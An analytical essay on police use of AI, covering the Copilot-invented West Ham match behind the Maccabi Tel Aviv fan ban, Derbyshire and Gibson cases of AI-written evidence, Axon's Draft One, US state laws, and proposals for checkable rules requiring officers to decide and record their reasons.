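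*Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*, a letter Cooke (2026) wrote as chief inspector of constabulary, lists eight inaccurate statements in a written report from the force. One was that Maccabi had last played in the UK against West Ham United on 9 November 2023, a match that never took place. Someone at the force told inspectors that the claim came from a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, and called it "an AI hallucination".

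The dates don't support the common claim that the West Ham match Copilot invented led to the ban. The claim appears, for example, in Police Professional's *Officer under criminal investigation over alleged AI-generated evidence* (2026), which says that fabricated references to crowd trouble were "used to justify" the ban.

| October 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 1st | The force holds a video meeting with Dutch commanders who policed Maccabi's match against Ajax in Amsterdam in 2024 |
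| 7th | Officers brief the advisory group orally, and Cooke finds almost nothing materially inaccurate |
| 10th | A senior commander sends the group a letter with inaccurate statements about Amsterdam |
| 16th | Officers brief the group again without repeating those statements, and the group advises excluding away fans |
| 24th | The group reconsiders the matter with a written police report that includes the West Ham match |

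The invented match appeared in the last of these documents, eight days after the group gave its advice, so it can't have caused the original decision.

AI may still have influenced that decision in another way. *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), a report by MPs on the Home Affairs Committee, states that some of the questionable claims in the letter of 10 October also came from an AI search. Cooke points out that the letter's inaccuracies would have been in the commanders' minds when they chose their recommendation, even though officers didn't repeat them on the 16th. Nobody can say how much they mattered. The force also had good intelligence about local tension and planned protests, and Cooke accepts that the match was high-risk.

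The report of 24 October was important because the group's chair had promised "a wholly fresh consideration of the issue", which was a chance to reverse the decision. Yet some of the information in the report had not gone through the force's intelligence staff, and the force's intelligence commander had no part in preparing the report. Cooke concluded that the force had not properly validated all its material. A quick check of West Ham's past results would have shown that the match was invented.

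Several other errors made Maccabi's supporters look more dangerous than the evidence did. The report said they had thrown members of the public into the river. Dutch police told inspectors that one person had gone into a canal, a Maccabi supporter apparently thrown in by members of a pro-Palestinian group. The report also said 5,000 Dutch officers were deployed, whereas the Dutch commanders said 1,200. The chief constable later described the higher figure as a "professional assumption", so officers also made errors without Copilot.

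Cooke found that *confirmation bias*, the tendency to favour information that fits an existing belief, had influenced the force's assessment, but he found no evidence that antisemitism had. Confirmation bias is close to the selective adherence that researchers observe in experiments. The force would probably have checked a search result saying that Maccabi's supporters had behaved impeccably in London.

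The force then struggled to say where the sentence about West Ham had come from. In December the chief constable, Craig Guildford, told the committee that it was the result of "social media scraping" and denied that AI was involved. On 6 January he said that the force did not use AI and that someone had found the match through Google. He told inspectors much the same. On 12 January he wrote to the committee to say that the sentence had come from Copilot.

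The Home Affairs Committee accepted that Guildford hadn't known about the unauthorised Copilot search or meant to mislead it. But it criticised his "remarkable lack of professional curiosity", because an MP had asked him about AI in December and other people in the force knew the answer by early January. More than ten weeks after the force submitted its report, its most senior officer could not correctly explain where one of the report's sentences came from.

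Guildford retired in January. The Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC), the watchdog for England and Wales, is investigating him and three other officers and staff for gross misconduct, according to Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026). The inspectorate's final report, published in September, recommends that chief constables set up robust quality checks for AI-assisted intelligence and risk assessments. It also recommends that members of safety advisory groups declare when they have used AI and treat generated material as always needing human verification. West Midlands Police says it has barred AI from similar intelligence work.

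Verification needs a definition if this recommendation is to help. Several people handled the report of 24 October, and Cooke says that it had approval from the most senior level of the force. Any of them could have read it carefully and found nothing odd about a football match between two real clubs on a plausible date. As Thorne argues, deciding that a text looks reasonable is a much weaker safeguard than checking it against the underlying evidence. (Thorne's own article describes the invented match as one between Maccabi and Aston Villa, a slip that a reader would be equally unlikely to notice.)

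### The Derbyshire allegations

The West Midlands error affected football supporters, while the allegations in Derbyshire concern criminal cases. In June 2026 Derbyshire Constabulary announced a criminal investigation into whether an officer had perverted the course of justice by using AI to create evidential material in a number of cases. The allegations remain unproven. The force removed the officer from frontline duties, and the Crown Prosecution Service contacted defence lawyers and courts about cases that might be affected.

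According to Thorne, the officer, a detective, allegedly told a chatbot to write case paperwork in ways meant to influence charging decisions. Several rape convictions are under review as a result. The investigation was continuing when Thorne wrote, and prosecutors had brought no charges.

A separate investigation concerns how an officer recorded decisions. The IOPC (2026) says Derbyshire referred a detective to it on 23 June for alleged gross misconduct. The detective is alleged to have used AI to create policy decisions, assess and manage risk and justify decision-making, and to have entered sensitive case information. HuffPost Greece's *Βρετανία*, relaying reports by the BBC and the Financial Times, describes the detective as a second officer, a detective chief inspector who allegedly used AI for decision logs. Detectives keep these logs to record why they took each step in an investigation,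 and defence lawyers may later examine them.

If that allegation is true, it is more serious than an invented fact in a summary. A decision log is supposed to record an officer's reasons, as evidence that she exercised professional judgment. Software can produce excellent reasons both for arresting a man and for leaving him alone. If a detective makes a decision and then asks a chatbot to justify it, the log no longer shows why she made it. If she asks the chatbot first and adopts its answer, the output has replaced her decision, but the decision still looks like her own in the log.

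Derbyshire had authorised Copilot in May 2025 to help officers draft reports and summarise information, on condition that they entered no operational, sensitive or personal data. Officers may have found those instructions hard to reconcile, because it is difficult to draft a report about a burglary without entering details of the crime. The IOPC (2026) warned police chiefs in October that unclear policies could lead officers to commit misconduct without realising it. At the time, it was running two investigations into AI-related gross misconduct and knew of others that forces were handling themselves.

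PoliceAI, the new national centre, had already told several forces to stop using AI to draft court statements and other material because of doubts about the tools' reliability, its head, Alex Murray, said in June. He knew of no prosecution that had collapsed because of AI misuse. That is only mildly reassuring, because a case can collapse for this reason only if somebody discovers that AI was involved. The pause doesn't settle what should happen when the tools improve, and the centre is developing software to prepare case files.

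### When the facts are right and the statement is still wrong

More reliable software would not have prevented the misuse in *R v Jerome Gibson*, which the Court of Appeal decided in September 2026. Gibson had pleaded guilty to offences including causing serious injury and threatening someone with a blade. Before sentencing, the court received a *victim personal statement*, in which a victim explains how a crime has affected them.

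A police officer produced the statement by giving Copilot the transcript of the victim's interview (Dolan and Hill, 2026, *AI-generated statements condemned by the Court of Appeal*). The officer asked for a text that would put the offence in a higher category of harm, achieve the longest sentence and "make a judge or reader weep".

The sentencing judge recognised the statement as rhetoric and relied only on a few facts the victim had actually given, such as her fear that Gibson meant to kill her. The Court of Appeal found that the statement hadn't increased Gibson's 44-month sentence, so this part of his appeal failed. But it called the officer's conduct "deplorable" and said that police must never produce a witness statement "in this way". The officer is under investigation over this and other cases.

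This statement was misleading because it presented an officer's attempt to lengthen an offender's sentence as a victim's description of her own suffering. A fact-checker might still have passed it, because it drew on things the victim had said. The court's words "in this way" leave some doubt about how far the prohibition extends. Dolan and Hill read the judgment as a criticism of corrupting evidence, which in this case happened to be done with AI. On that reading, the court did not forbid an officer to use software to correct the spelling in a statement the victim has dictated.

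### From body-camera audio to a signed report

American police have gone further with products built specifically for drafting. The best known is Draft One, which Axon, a large supplier of body cameras, launched in 2024. It turns a recording into a report in five steps:

1. The officer's body camera records an incident and uploads the file.
2. Software transcribes the audio.
3. A large language model turns the transcript into a narrative in the style of a police report, with marked gaps for details the officer needs to add.
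4. The officer fills the gaps and edits the text.
5. The officer confirms that the text is accurate, transfers it to the department's records system and signs the report.

The model works from what people said. If a man silently hands over a bag, or a room smells of petrol, the transcript omits it unless somebody mentioned it. So the officer must notice what is missing from a draft that looks complete.

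A department could count how many wrong sentences its officers had fixed, and how many correct ones they had made wrong, by comparing each first draft with the recording and the signed report. But Axon designed Draft One not to keep the first draft, as the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, reported in *Axon's Draft One Is Designed to Defy Transparency* (2025). An Axon product manager explained that stored drafts would create more disclosure work for police and prosecutors. Without the draft, a reader of the final report can't tell how much the officer changed, if anything.

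Axon has also offered an optional setting that inserts obvious errors into the draft for the officer to remove. This catches officers who sign without reading, but an officer who reads the draft without playing the recording would spot the inserted errors and still miss a plausible mistake.

### Time saved

The main argument for these tools is that officers spend too much of each shift typing. In *No Man's Hand*, Adams, Barter and colleagues (2024) tested whether AI assistance saves time, using a randomised trial of 85 patrol officers and 755 reports at the police department in Manchester, New Hampshire. It had no statistically significant effect on how long officers took to write reports. The researchers also compared 6,084 reports from a full year and again found no saving.

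This evidence comes from one medium-sized department using an early version of the product, and a later version might do better. A small saving could also have gone undetected. But vendors have claimed reductions of 80 to 90 per cent, and an effect that large should be hard to miss in 755 reports.

The trial measured speed but not accuracy, so it doesn't show whether officers used the time they saved on typing to check the draft. If they did, the tool might have improved their reports without saving time overall. A department that buys the tool to save time has an incentive to discourage that checking. Future trials should therefore record errors as well as time, ideally by having someone compare a sample of reports with the footage.

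### What a draft does to memory

An officer's report and a camera's recording are normally two sources of evidence about the same event. A lawyer who has both can check whether the camera missed something behind the officer or the officer misremembered what she heard. If software writes the report from the recording, this comparison is less useful, because the report repeats whatever the transcript contains and is no longer independent of the recording.

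The American Civil Liberties Union raised this objection in 2024 and warned that reading a generated account could alter what the officer remembers. If a suspect says "I never took it" and the software transcribes it as "I have to take it", an officer who reads the draft an hour later may remember hearing the incorrect words. When she testifies a year later, she will probably refresh her memory from the report and sincerely confirm the mistake.

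Psychologists have shown repeatedly that people can absorb false details from an account they read after an event. Most of those experiments didn't involve police officers editing drafts of their own reports, so they show that the risk is real but not how large it is for officers. Reports written without AI carry the risk too, because officers watch footage, talk to colleagues and reuse stock phrases. A good transcript also preserves a suspect's exact words better than memory does.

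Having the officer dictate a short account before opening the draft would be a sensible precaution. Participants likewise answered first in the most successful version of Green and Chen's experiment. The department would then have the officer's recollection, the recording and the generated draft as separate records. This would add a few minutes per report, reducing the time the product is meant to save.

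### Two state laws on generated reports

In 2025, Utah and California passed laws on AI-written police reports, Senate Bill 180 (SB 180) and Senate Bill 524 (SB 524) respectively. California's law has applied since January 2026 and requires considerably more than Utah's.

| | Utah, SB 180 | California, SB 524 |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | The report says that it contains AI-generated content | The report says that AI wrote all or part of it, and names the program |
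| Signature | The author certifies having read and reviewed the report for accuracy | The officer verifies having reviewed the contents, and that the facts are true and correct |
| First draft | No duty to keep it | The agency keeps it for as long as it keeps the final report |
| Other records | No duty to keep an audit trail | The agency records who used AI and which footage it drew on |

A Utah officer signs to certify that she reviewed the report, so her certification is still honest if she reads closely but misses a false sentence. A California officer also certifies that the facts are true. That gives her more reason to check them, but she may be vouching for things she can't know, such as what happened before she arrived. Neither law requires the officer to compare the draft with the recording.

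Because California requires police to keep the first draft, a defence lawyer who suspects that a confession appears only because of a transcription error can ask for the draft and the footage and see where the words came from. The law also provides that a draft isn't the officer's statement, so a lawyer can't treat every sentence the officer deleted as something she once said. This seems fair, as long as the court can still see what she deleted.

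Even the Californian records could miss the worst feature of the *Gibson* case, which was what the officer asked Copilot to write. They identify the user and the footage, but the law doesn't expressly require an agency to keep the instructions that the user typed. Copilot's first draft of the victim's statement would have shown a judge only that the prose was overwrought, whereas the request for tears and a longer sentence showed what the officer was trying to do.

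### What an officer's signature certifies

English practice has never required witnesses to write their own statements. Officers routinely write them from what a witness says, and lawyers help with drafting. Dolan and Hill explain that the statement must accurately reflect the witness's own uninfluenced evidence, keep to facts and leave out argument. The witness must read it or hear it read, adopt it as true and sign it. A generated draft could in principle meet all these requirements, but a shaken victim who reads a fluent account of her own ordeal may sign it because it sounds right.

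The value of an officer's signature depends on what she is signing. If software has summarised 30 witness statements, she can check the summary against them, and so can anyone else who has them. If it has drafted her account of an arrest, the recording will settle some points, but only she knows what she saw off camera and why she was suspicious. The only way to check an entry giving her reasons for a decision is to ask her, so there is little case for having software write it.

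Dolan and Hill suggest changing the standard declaration of truth so that people either confirm that a statement is their own and not a product of AI, or say that they used AI to help. Disclosure alone won't establish that the statement is accurate, but a defence lawyer who knows AI was used can ask the questions that Thorne lists, including what information the software received, what it produced and whether anybody checked each claim against the original evidence. Asking the software how it reached its answer can't replace these questions, because the explanation may also be made up.

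Courts need not abandon a trial whenever a witness has used AI. Canadian Lawyer's *UK trial halts over witness’ AI use* describes a case in which a judge stopped a trial after ruling that a witness's use of AI had made a fair trial impossible for the defendant. The Court of Appeal reversed the decision, ordered a retrial, and told lawyers in future cases to explore all the ways the trial process could deal with any prejudice. Those might include questioning the witness about how she used the software, which is far easier if she kept a record.

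A recent prosecution shows that a second approval may add little. In April 2026 a senior prosecutor decided to continue a case against a boy over something he allegedly did at age 11. Her written record referred three times to a Court of Appeal judgment that does not exist. The Chief Crown Prosecutor confirmed her decision six days later. Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Relied on Nonexistent Case in Decision to Prosecute Child* (2026) cites a Guardian report that the reference is understood to have come from an AI response during an internet search.

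The High Court called the prosecutor's explanation "unsatisfactory", though it held that the error made no difference to the outcome. The boy's lawyers discovered the error when they looked for the judgment and couldn't find it, but only after the prosecution service disclosed the record on 7 October. Two prosecutors had approved the decision more than five months earlier.

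## The case for an explicit rule, and what police policies now say

Two prosecutors approved the case that relied on a non-existent judgment, so neither of them broke a rule that a human must make the decision. A force that wants more protection than this needs an *explicit rule*, a written instruction that specifies what an output may not settle and who must settle it instead. The argument for having one has four premises:

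1. Law and public legitimacy place certain decisions with an officer.
2. People drift towards following a machine's outputs.
3. If no rule divides the work between officers and software, then software defaults, workloads and suppliers will divide it.
4. A force can teach and audit a stated rule, and an officer can breach it.

If all four are true, whoever governs police AI should state the rule. Each is partly true.

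### Testing the premises

Under *O'Hara*, the constable who makes an arrest must personally suspect the person, so the law clearly places that decision with an officer. The law is much less clear about other decisions; no equivalent case requires an officer to choose which burglary reports a force closes, and nobody expects a constable to black out the addresses in a case file by hand. The premise extends a little further on grounds of legitimacy, because a woman whose report the police have closed can reasonably expect somebody to explain why, whether or not she has a legal right to an explanation. The premise therefore supports a rule for decisions that seriously affect people, including decisions to take no action, but not for every use of software.

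A force also can't rely on a tool's limited data to keep these decisions with officers. *Algorithmic risk assessment policing models*, the study of Durham's HART, infers from the tool's limited data that it could "only support human decision-makers, rather than replace them". The missing data are a good reason not to let HART replace anyone's decision, but they don't prevent it. If a custody officer adopts every forecast, the tool has replaced her judgment even though it has less information than she does.

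People don't always drift towards following outputs. The Dutch officers trusted advice slightly more when they had expected it, and the Allegheny call workers showed some ability to spot wrong scores. But the experiments do support the weaker claim that a force can't count on its officers to reject wrong outputs, and that is enough for the argument for an explicit rule. Officers will sometimes arrest the wrong person whether they accept every match or only the matches they expected.

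If a force has no rule for dividing work between officers and software, other people decide the division. Whoever sets the threshold for a face search determines how many candidates a detective sees, and Axon decided that departments using Draft One would have no first draft to inspect. Workload also affects the division. Ben Green, who ran the risk-score experiments with Chen, told the Financial Times that human overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review, according to Hindi (2025), in *Green*.

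General-purpose chatbots make the problem worse, because a force may never have decided to use them. The Council on Criminal Justice, an American think tank, notes in *Assessing AI for criminal justice* (2026) that staff often adopt such tools informally, without a purchase that would prompt a review. The Copilot search in the West Midlands was an example of this informal use.

Officers sometimes keep the decision without a written rule. If the lawsuit over Angela Lipps's arrest is accurate, police in West Fargo refused to seek charges based on the same match that a Fargo detective presented as an identification. But without a rule, the result depends on which department has the case. A written rule doesn't remove the pressure on officers, though. If a force requires ten minutes of checking for each match but gives its examiners time for only two minutes, they will check only as much as their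 workload allows.

Whether a force can teach and audit a rule depends on its wording. A rule that says only that a human makes the final decision doesn't tell recruits what to do differently, and an auditor will find an officer's name on every arrest. An officer who clicks "accept" on fifty matches in a row still complies with it. In Detroit, by contrast, police may not seek an arrest warrant on a match and a line-up alone, so an auditor can check the file for further evidence. Manheim and Homewood (2025) make a similar point about AI regulation in general, warning that requirements for "human oversight" risk writing vague and inconsistent ideas into law.

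Even a clear rule achieves little if nobody enforces it. The Washington Post found American police ignoring their own standards for face matches. The argument for an explicit rule therefore supports a narrower conclusion than the usual one, namely that police need a checkable rule for serious decisions, backed by enough time and enforcement. It also relies on the unstated assumption that such a rule does more good than harm, which Green disputes.

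### Green's case against oversight rules

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 such policies, which take three approaches. Some restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, some require that staff keep their discretion, and some require human involvement to be meaningful.

Green argues that all three approaches fail because people can't reliably do the job the policies give them, even with popular remedies such as explanations.

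He adds that the policies do harm by making flawed tools look acceptable. An agency can answer its critics by promising that a person will check every output. If the tool makes a mistake, the agency and the supplier can blame the person who should have caught it. His examples include a wrongful arrest in Detroit. The arrest of Alvi Choudhury in Southampton fits this pattern, because Thames Valley Police defended it by citing its officers' visual assessment.

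Green would put the burden on the institution instead of the individual reviewer. Before adopting an algorithm for a decision, an agency would have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that the proposed human oversight works. It could go ahead only if its justification received approval through a democratic public process.

Green has stronger evidence about how well people oversee algorithms than about the effects of oversight policies. He compares what the policies require of reviewers with research on how well people perform such tasks. He doesn't compare agencies that have an oversight rule with similar agencies that don't, so his survey can't show that officers would make fewer mistakes without one. A rule could also allow agencies to use a tool only if officers have the kind of information and authority that helped the Allegheny workers.

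The charge of false reassurance is harder to answer. The College of Policing's *Data-driven technologies* (2025) is partly meant to give the public "clear assurances of the safeguards in place", and a vague promise of human control can reassure people even if nobody is checking. The best answer is to accept Green's demand for evidence. If a force can't show that its officers catch a tool's errors, it should not be allowed to count their review as a safeguard. It would then have to defend the tool as if nobody reviewed its outputs, or stop using it.

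On those terms, an explicit rule would give agencies a reason to reject some tools, and much of the disagreement with Green would disappear. His proposal mainly governs whether an agency adopts an algorithm, so even after a force has properly approved a face search, patrol officers still need a rule on what they may do with a match.

### Existing law, bans and full automation

Arrest law and data-protection law leave gaps that an explicit rule could fill, such as wrongly closed cases and tools that a force has labelled as decision support. Privacy International, a campaign group, told the College of Policing in a consultation response that police should already be assessing their tools under existing law but didn't appear to be doing so.

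A force that overlooks a statute may overlook a policy too, though a specific rule is at least easier to apply. A sergeant may need legal advice to judge whether human involvement was "meaningful", but she can see for herself that a file contains no evidence besides the match.

The UK government also treats the current law on biometrics as unsettled. In December 2025 the Home Office began consulting on a new legal framework, which PROBabLE Futures (2026) called a "once-in-a-generation opportunity".

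Some opponents of police AI would go further and ban any tool that is safe only if a person catches its mistakes. They may be right for certain decisions. The HART study proposes keeping algorithms out of decisions that could affect the right to life or the fundamentals of a fair trial. As a general principle, though, the same reasoning would stop police from listening to informants, who can lie, and witnesses, who can misremember. Police instead look for corroboration of what these people say. The case for a ban is strongest where police can't corroborate a tool's output in time or where its errors fall mainly on one group.

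Liberty's *Demand Limits on Police AI*, a petition by the British civil liberties organisation, takes a middle position. It calls for independent testing before any deployment, continuous monitoring afterwards, and a ban on systems that prove unsafe or discriminatory. These measures would complement an explicit rule, because testing the software alone can't show how officers will use its outputs.

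The opposite objection is that some tasks don't need an officer at all. Redaction is the usual example. Suppose the police must remove 2,000 personal details from a case file before sharing it. A clerk misses 1 per cent, or 20, while software misses 0.2 per cent, or four. If the clerk then checks every page and finds half of what the software missed, two details remain, but the check has used up much of the time the software saved. A force could reasonably keep the full check for files in which one missed address could get a witness killed, and check only a sample of the rest.

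The Policing Project, a research centre at New York University's law school, allows for this in its draft model state law. Under its *Our Framework*, a system may run without human oversight if oversight is neither practicable nor useful, for example because human review would make the results less reliable. Tests must first show that the system meets an "exceptionally high performance threshold" set by a regulator. The weak point is one of the examples in the accompanying note, a system whose design prevents people from understanding how it reached its conclusion. A supplier shouldn't be able to avoid human review by building a system nobody can understand, even if it performs well in tests.

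It is also easy to mistake a serious decision for a clerical one. The College of Policing's *Deciding when to use AI* (2025) recommends that inexperienced forces start with well-established uses away from the front line. Its list includes redaction, but also software that analyses voice calls and routes them to the best source of help. If that software sends the burglary victim to a recorded message instead of the control room, the routing determines how soon she gets help. A rule that permits full automation should therefore sort tasks by the harm an error could do, however administrative they look.

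### Principles and duties

Existing policies vary in how binding they are. A *principle* declares what an organisation values or intends. A *duty* requires an identifiable person or body to do or not do something, and is worded so that others can check whether they complied.

The National Police Chiefs' Council's *Covenant for Using Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Policing* (2023) sets out principles that all members of the council endorsed in September 2023. Everyone who develops or uses AI in policing must "give due regard" to the Covenant, but an officer can give due regard to a principle and still conclude that something else matters more. According to UKAuthority's *Police adviser publishes principles for use of AI*, chief constables and the elected police and crime commissioners who oversee forces are responsible for upholding the Covenant.

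The College of Policing incorporates the Covenant into its own guidance, which contains the best-known British statement of the limit on AI's role: "The technology does not make the final decision." This too is a principle rather than an explicit rule. The College's *Building AI-enabled tools and systems* (2025) explains how to put the guidance into practice but "does not introduce new obligations".

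The College of Policing's *Ongoing monitoring* (2025) comes closer to creating a duty. It says each force's policy will need to set out how much human oversight each AI tool requires. An inspector could check whether a force has done this. But the College leaves the content to each force, so a chief constable could comply by writing that an officer will review all matches.

Victoria Police, an Australian state force, uses stronger language. Under its policy, no AI technology should ever exercise police powers or responsibilities alone, and there "must always be a human decision-maker in any process involving AI". The force has a duty to follow this rule, but the policy names no penalty for a breach.

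The American documents are more detailed but not yet binding. The Council on Criminal Justice provides checklists for every stage from buying a tool to reviewing it each year, but says they are "not intended to be rigid" and invites agencies to adapt them. The Policing Project's *AI Governance Framework* is an early draft that the organisation expects to revise substantially. If a state enacted it, a regulator could investigate breaches, issue binding orders and award damages. The Policing Project has also written *Police AI Policies*, a short policy that a department could adopt now, with penalties up to dismissal.

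Oswald, Grace and colleagues (2018) drew on the HART project to develop ALGO-CARE, a checklist of questions for a force to answer before it deploys an algorithm. The demands in Liberty's petition would become duties only if Parliament passed them into law.

| Policy | Decisions covered | What it forbids | Who decides | What proves compliance | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| College of Policing, with the Covenant | Those that may affect individuals, groups or communities | Technology making the final decision | The "human-in-the-loop" | Records of how the force adopted the tool | Principle, plus a requirement to set oversight for each tool |
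| Victoria Police | Any process involving AI | AI exercising police powers alone or determining outcomes | A human decision-maker | Regular expert audits | Duty on the force, no stated penalty |
| Council on Criminal Justice | All criminal justice AI, with more safeguards for higher risks | Autonomous decisions about liberty with no possibility of substantial human review | An operator with authority to override | Reasons for overrides, published override rates, audit trails for higher-risk tools | Voluntary |
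| Policing Project, draft law | AI that affects rights or safety | Any unauthorised use | An officer or expert, depending on the tool | Reports, audits and investigations | Duty if a state enacts it |
| *Police AI Policies* | AI in investigations and police records | Discriminatory targeting | Not specified | Disclosure to prosecutors and a yearly audit of logs | Duty if a department adopts it |
| ALGO-CARE | Algorithmic risk assessments | Nothing outright | An officer who keeps discretion | Whatever audit the force describes | Checklist |
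| Liberty | Every AI-assisted decision | Systems that nobody can audit, or that prove unsafe or discriminatory | Not specified, but a named human is accountable | A traceable record | Demand for legislation |

### Two decisions under the policies

In the burglary case, the overnight closure of the woman's low-scoring report and the arrest logged as "face match, lives nearby" show how much these differences matter.

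The broad declarations cover the closed report surprisingly well. The College of Policing's *Data ethics principles* calls for a human to make the final decision wherever there is a risk of an impact on an individual, and losing an investigation is an impact. Victoria's policy would also rule out the closure, because no human made the decision. The UK's statutory rules, by contrast, might not apply. The woman couldn't easily enforce either policy, but a police inspector could cite the College's principle in a critical report.

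The same declarations would have made almost no difference to the arrest. The detective chose to act on the match and a constable made the arrest, so the technology didn't make the final decision. Because the declarations cover only the "final" decision, they also leave out everything the software determined earlier, such as which ten of 19 million photographs the detective saw.

Victoria's ban on AI that "determines outcomes" might cover the arrest, because an output can determine an outcome even if a person signs the form. This wording comes closest to a ban on decision replacement. But to apply it, an auditor would need to know whether the detective would have dropped a poor match, and the policy doesn't require anyone to record that.

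The Council on Criminal Justice would treat the face search as a substantial risk because it influences an arrest. But the Council's screening question for prohibited systems is only whether substantial human review is possible, much like the weak UK test for the intelligence services. The face search would pass if the detective could reject its matches, even if she never does.

The Policing Project's draft law would let the regulator require a forensic examiner to reach the same result independently before police could act on a face match. That might well have prevented the arrest. The draft calls this "corroboration", but like the extra sign-offs in Detroit, it adds no independent evidence, so a careful regulator would also require some.

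A rule that covers only AI could miss simpler tools that officers follow just as readily, such as Spain's VioGén. *Risk assessment tools in policing contexts* examines HART together with the Active Risk Management System, which every force in England and Wales uses. The College partly avoids the problem by using the broader term "data-driven technologies".

### A name and a record

Most of the policies assign the decision to "a human" without specifying whether that means the examiner, the detective or the patrol officer. Liberty demands that a named person be accountable for every AI-assisted decision, which would end that ambiguity and make it harder for a force to say that "the system" picked a suspect.

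But the person who is accountable isn't necessarily the person who decided. A force could hold the patrol officer accountable for every arrest, even when she saw only an address and the words "face match". She would then be what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. Liberty reduces this risk by also demanding training and a regulator. *Police AI Policies* suggests adding a chief AI officer who oversees evaluation and training, responds to complaints and can withdraw an officer's access to a tool. If one person were accountable for the arrest and another for the tool, an investigator could ask each about what they controlled.

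Policies often call for records of how a force chose an AI tool, when they should call for records of how an officer decided to act on its output. The College of Policing's *The governance and risk assessment process of artificial intelligence (AI)* advises forces to document which tools they considered and how an ethics committee's advice affected the outcome. Such a file could show that a force chose its face-search software carefully, but not what the detective compared on the day of an arrest.

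The Council on Criminal Justice gets closer by asking agencies to document every override with the operator's reasons. But operators don't have to give reasons for accepting an output, which again makes accepting quicker. For higher-risk tools, the council recommends logging all use, which would at least show what operators accepted. It also advises agencies to publish how often operators override the system, but that rate alone doesn't show whether they catch errors.

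Disclosure is the strongest part of *Police AI Policies*. If an investigation leads to a prosecution, police must tell the prosecutor which AI system they used and what it did, such as generating a lead. A detective who hides the match could lose her job. Yet none of the ten provisions requires an officer to make the decision, or to have any evidence besides the match before making an arrest. A detective who discloses the match and acts on nothing else has complied. (The Policing Project does advise departments that they may need a separate policy for face recognition.)

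ALGO-CARE has the opposite weakness. Its first question addresses whether the algorithm supports or replaces the officer's decision, but nobody has to prove the answer. Under "A" for "Advisory", a force must ask whether it uses the algorithm in an advisory capacity and whether an officer keeps decision-making discretion. *RUDI* (Sayer and colleagues, 2025) calls ALGO-CARE one of the most comprehensive frameworks available to police and notes a lack of national guidelines. The UK government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation attached ALGO-CARE to its *Ethical Decision-Making Guidance for Police Use of Data Analytics* (2021). Even so, a force can answer "yes" to both questions before any officer has used the software.

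A force could support its answer with evidence from a pilot like Durham's, in which custody officers made forecasts alongside HART's. In the early results, the officers agreed with the tool only 55.5 per cent of the time. They tended to avoid the extremes, predicting moderate risk in 61.4 per cent of cases.

Suppose a force made its officers record a forecast before they saw the tool's and found the same level of agreement. If their final decisions then followed the tool in 950 of 1,000 cases, they would have abandoned their own forecast in at least 395. They might have had good reasons, but the force would have to learn those reasons before calling the tool advisory.

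## Writing a rule that can be checked

A force can learn its officers' reasons only if its rule requires them to write some down. CENTRIC, a research centre, produced *Guidance for Implementing AI Accountability in Policing* (2025) for a British project called AI Accountability for Policing and Security (AIPAS). The guidance calls for a human to be the ultimate decision-maker wherever AI affects the public, and lists questions for chief officers, users and oversight bodies. One question for users is whether they know when and how to overrule the system. If an officer answers yes, nobody can tell whether that is true. A checkable clause states who must do what and before which step, and produces a record that someone else can inspect. The sample clauses below are illustrations, not an existing force's policy.

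### What an output may lead to

A force can begin by listing the decisions it will never leave to software, so that managers can't treat the closure of a victim's report as mere administration:

> No output may settle a decision to stop, search, arrest, detain, charge or use force against a person, to close a victim's report, or to set or reduce a victim's protection. The officer named in the case record makes the decision.

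The closed reports would probably take the most officer time. A force that closes 6,000 burglary reports a year would need 500 hours for an officer to spend five minutes on each.

The rule must also limit what officers may do with each kind of output. Otherwise police can start using a tool for more than its original purpose. CENTRIC gives the example of facial recognition that police introduce for serious crimes and later use to monitor peaceful protesters.

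| Output | What it may lead to by itself | What needs more than the output |
|---|---|---|
| Face match from a stored image | Inquiries about the person | A line-up, search or arrest |
| Live alert | An approach and a question | Detention or arrest |
| Risk score or grade | A review, or temporary extra protection | Lower protection, or closing the case |
| Generated text | A draft for its author to check | Use in a report, statement or case file |

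For a face match, "more" should mean corroboration, and the rule has to define what counts as corroboration. Otherwise, an officer could count a colleague's glance at the same photograph, or the fact that the suspect lives nearby.

> Before a line-up, search or arrest that follows a match, the officer must record a fact that connects the person with this offence and does not come from the match. Another comparison of the same faces does not count, nor does a fact that is true of many innocent people. If waiting would put someone in immediate danger, the officer may act on other lawful grounds and must record the danger.

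Detroit has tried both a loose rule and a strict one. Its 2019 policy treated a match as a lead that could never be the sole basis for an arrest, according to BridgeDetroit, a local news site. Police still wrongly arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, after a false match in 2023. The 2024 settlement introduced the strict rule, which requires independent evidence before an arrest. The order of the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan also requires the report on each match to state how many other photographs of the same person are in the database, and their dates. If the database has five photographs of the person and the software picked out only one, the detective has reason to doubt the match.

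Strict rules may mean that police solve fewer crimes. Detroit ran about 100 face searches in 2023, 28 in 2024 and nine in 2025, and only one of those nine produced a lead. The department attributes the fall to the new policy. But it told BridgeDetroit that it has no figures on how often searches lead to arrests or convictions, so it can't show how many wrongful arrests the policy prevented or how many offenders escaped because of it. The department has finished the audit of old cases that the settlement required, but couldn't immediately provide a summary of the findings. A force that adopts similar rules should record the outcomes of its searches from the first day.

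### What the officer records

Once an officer has seen an output, it is hard to know what she would have decided without it. People in Green and Chen's experiments were also most accurate when they answered first. Where time allows, the rule should therefore fix the order:

> Before the system shows its output, the officer must enter a provisional decision and the main reason for it. The system must lock both entries.

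Kent Police has a partial version of this. Its Evidence-Based Investigative Tool (EBIT) estimates whether further investigation of a minor assault or public order offence would lead to a charge, a caution or a similar result. *The Evidence-Based Investigative Tool (EBIT)* (McFadzien, Pughsley and colleagues, 2020) explains that control-room staff answer questions about the case but don't see the score, so they can't treat one just below the cut-off as nearly good enough. But they do see the software's advice to investigate the case, close it or send it to a supervisor, and the published procedure has no step for recording their own view before they see it.

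A provisional entry takes about a minute. Some officers will enter whatever they expect the software to recommend, to avoid a disagreement later.

The officer should also give a reason for every final decision, so that agreeing with the output is no quicker than overriding it.

> The officer must record the fact that decided the matter and where it came from. "The system recommended it" is not a reason.

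This adds another minute or two. An auditor can find stock phrases by searching for identical entries.

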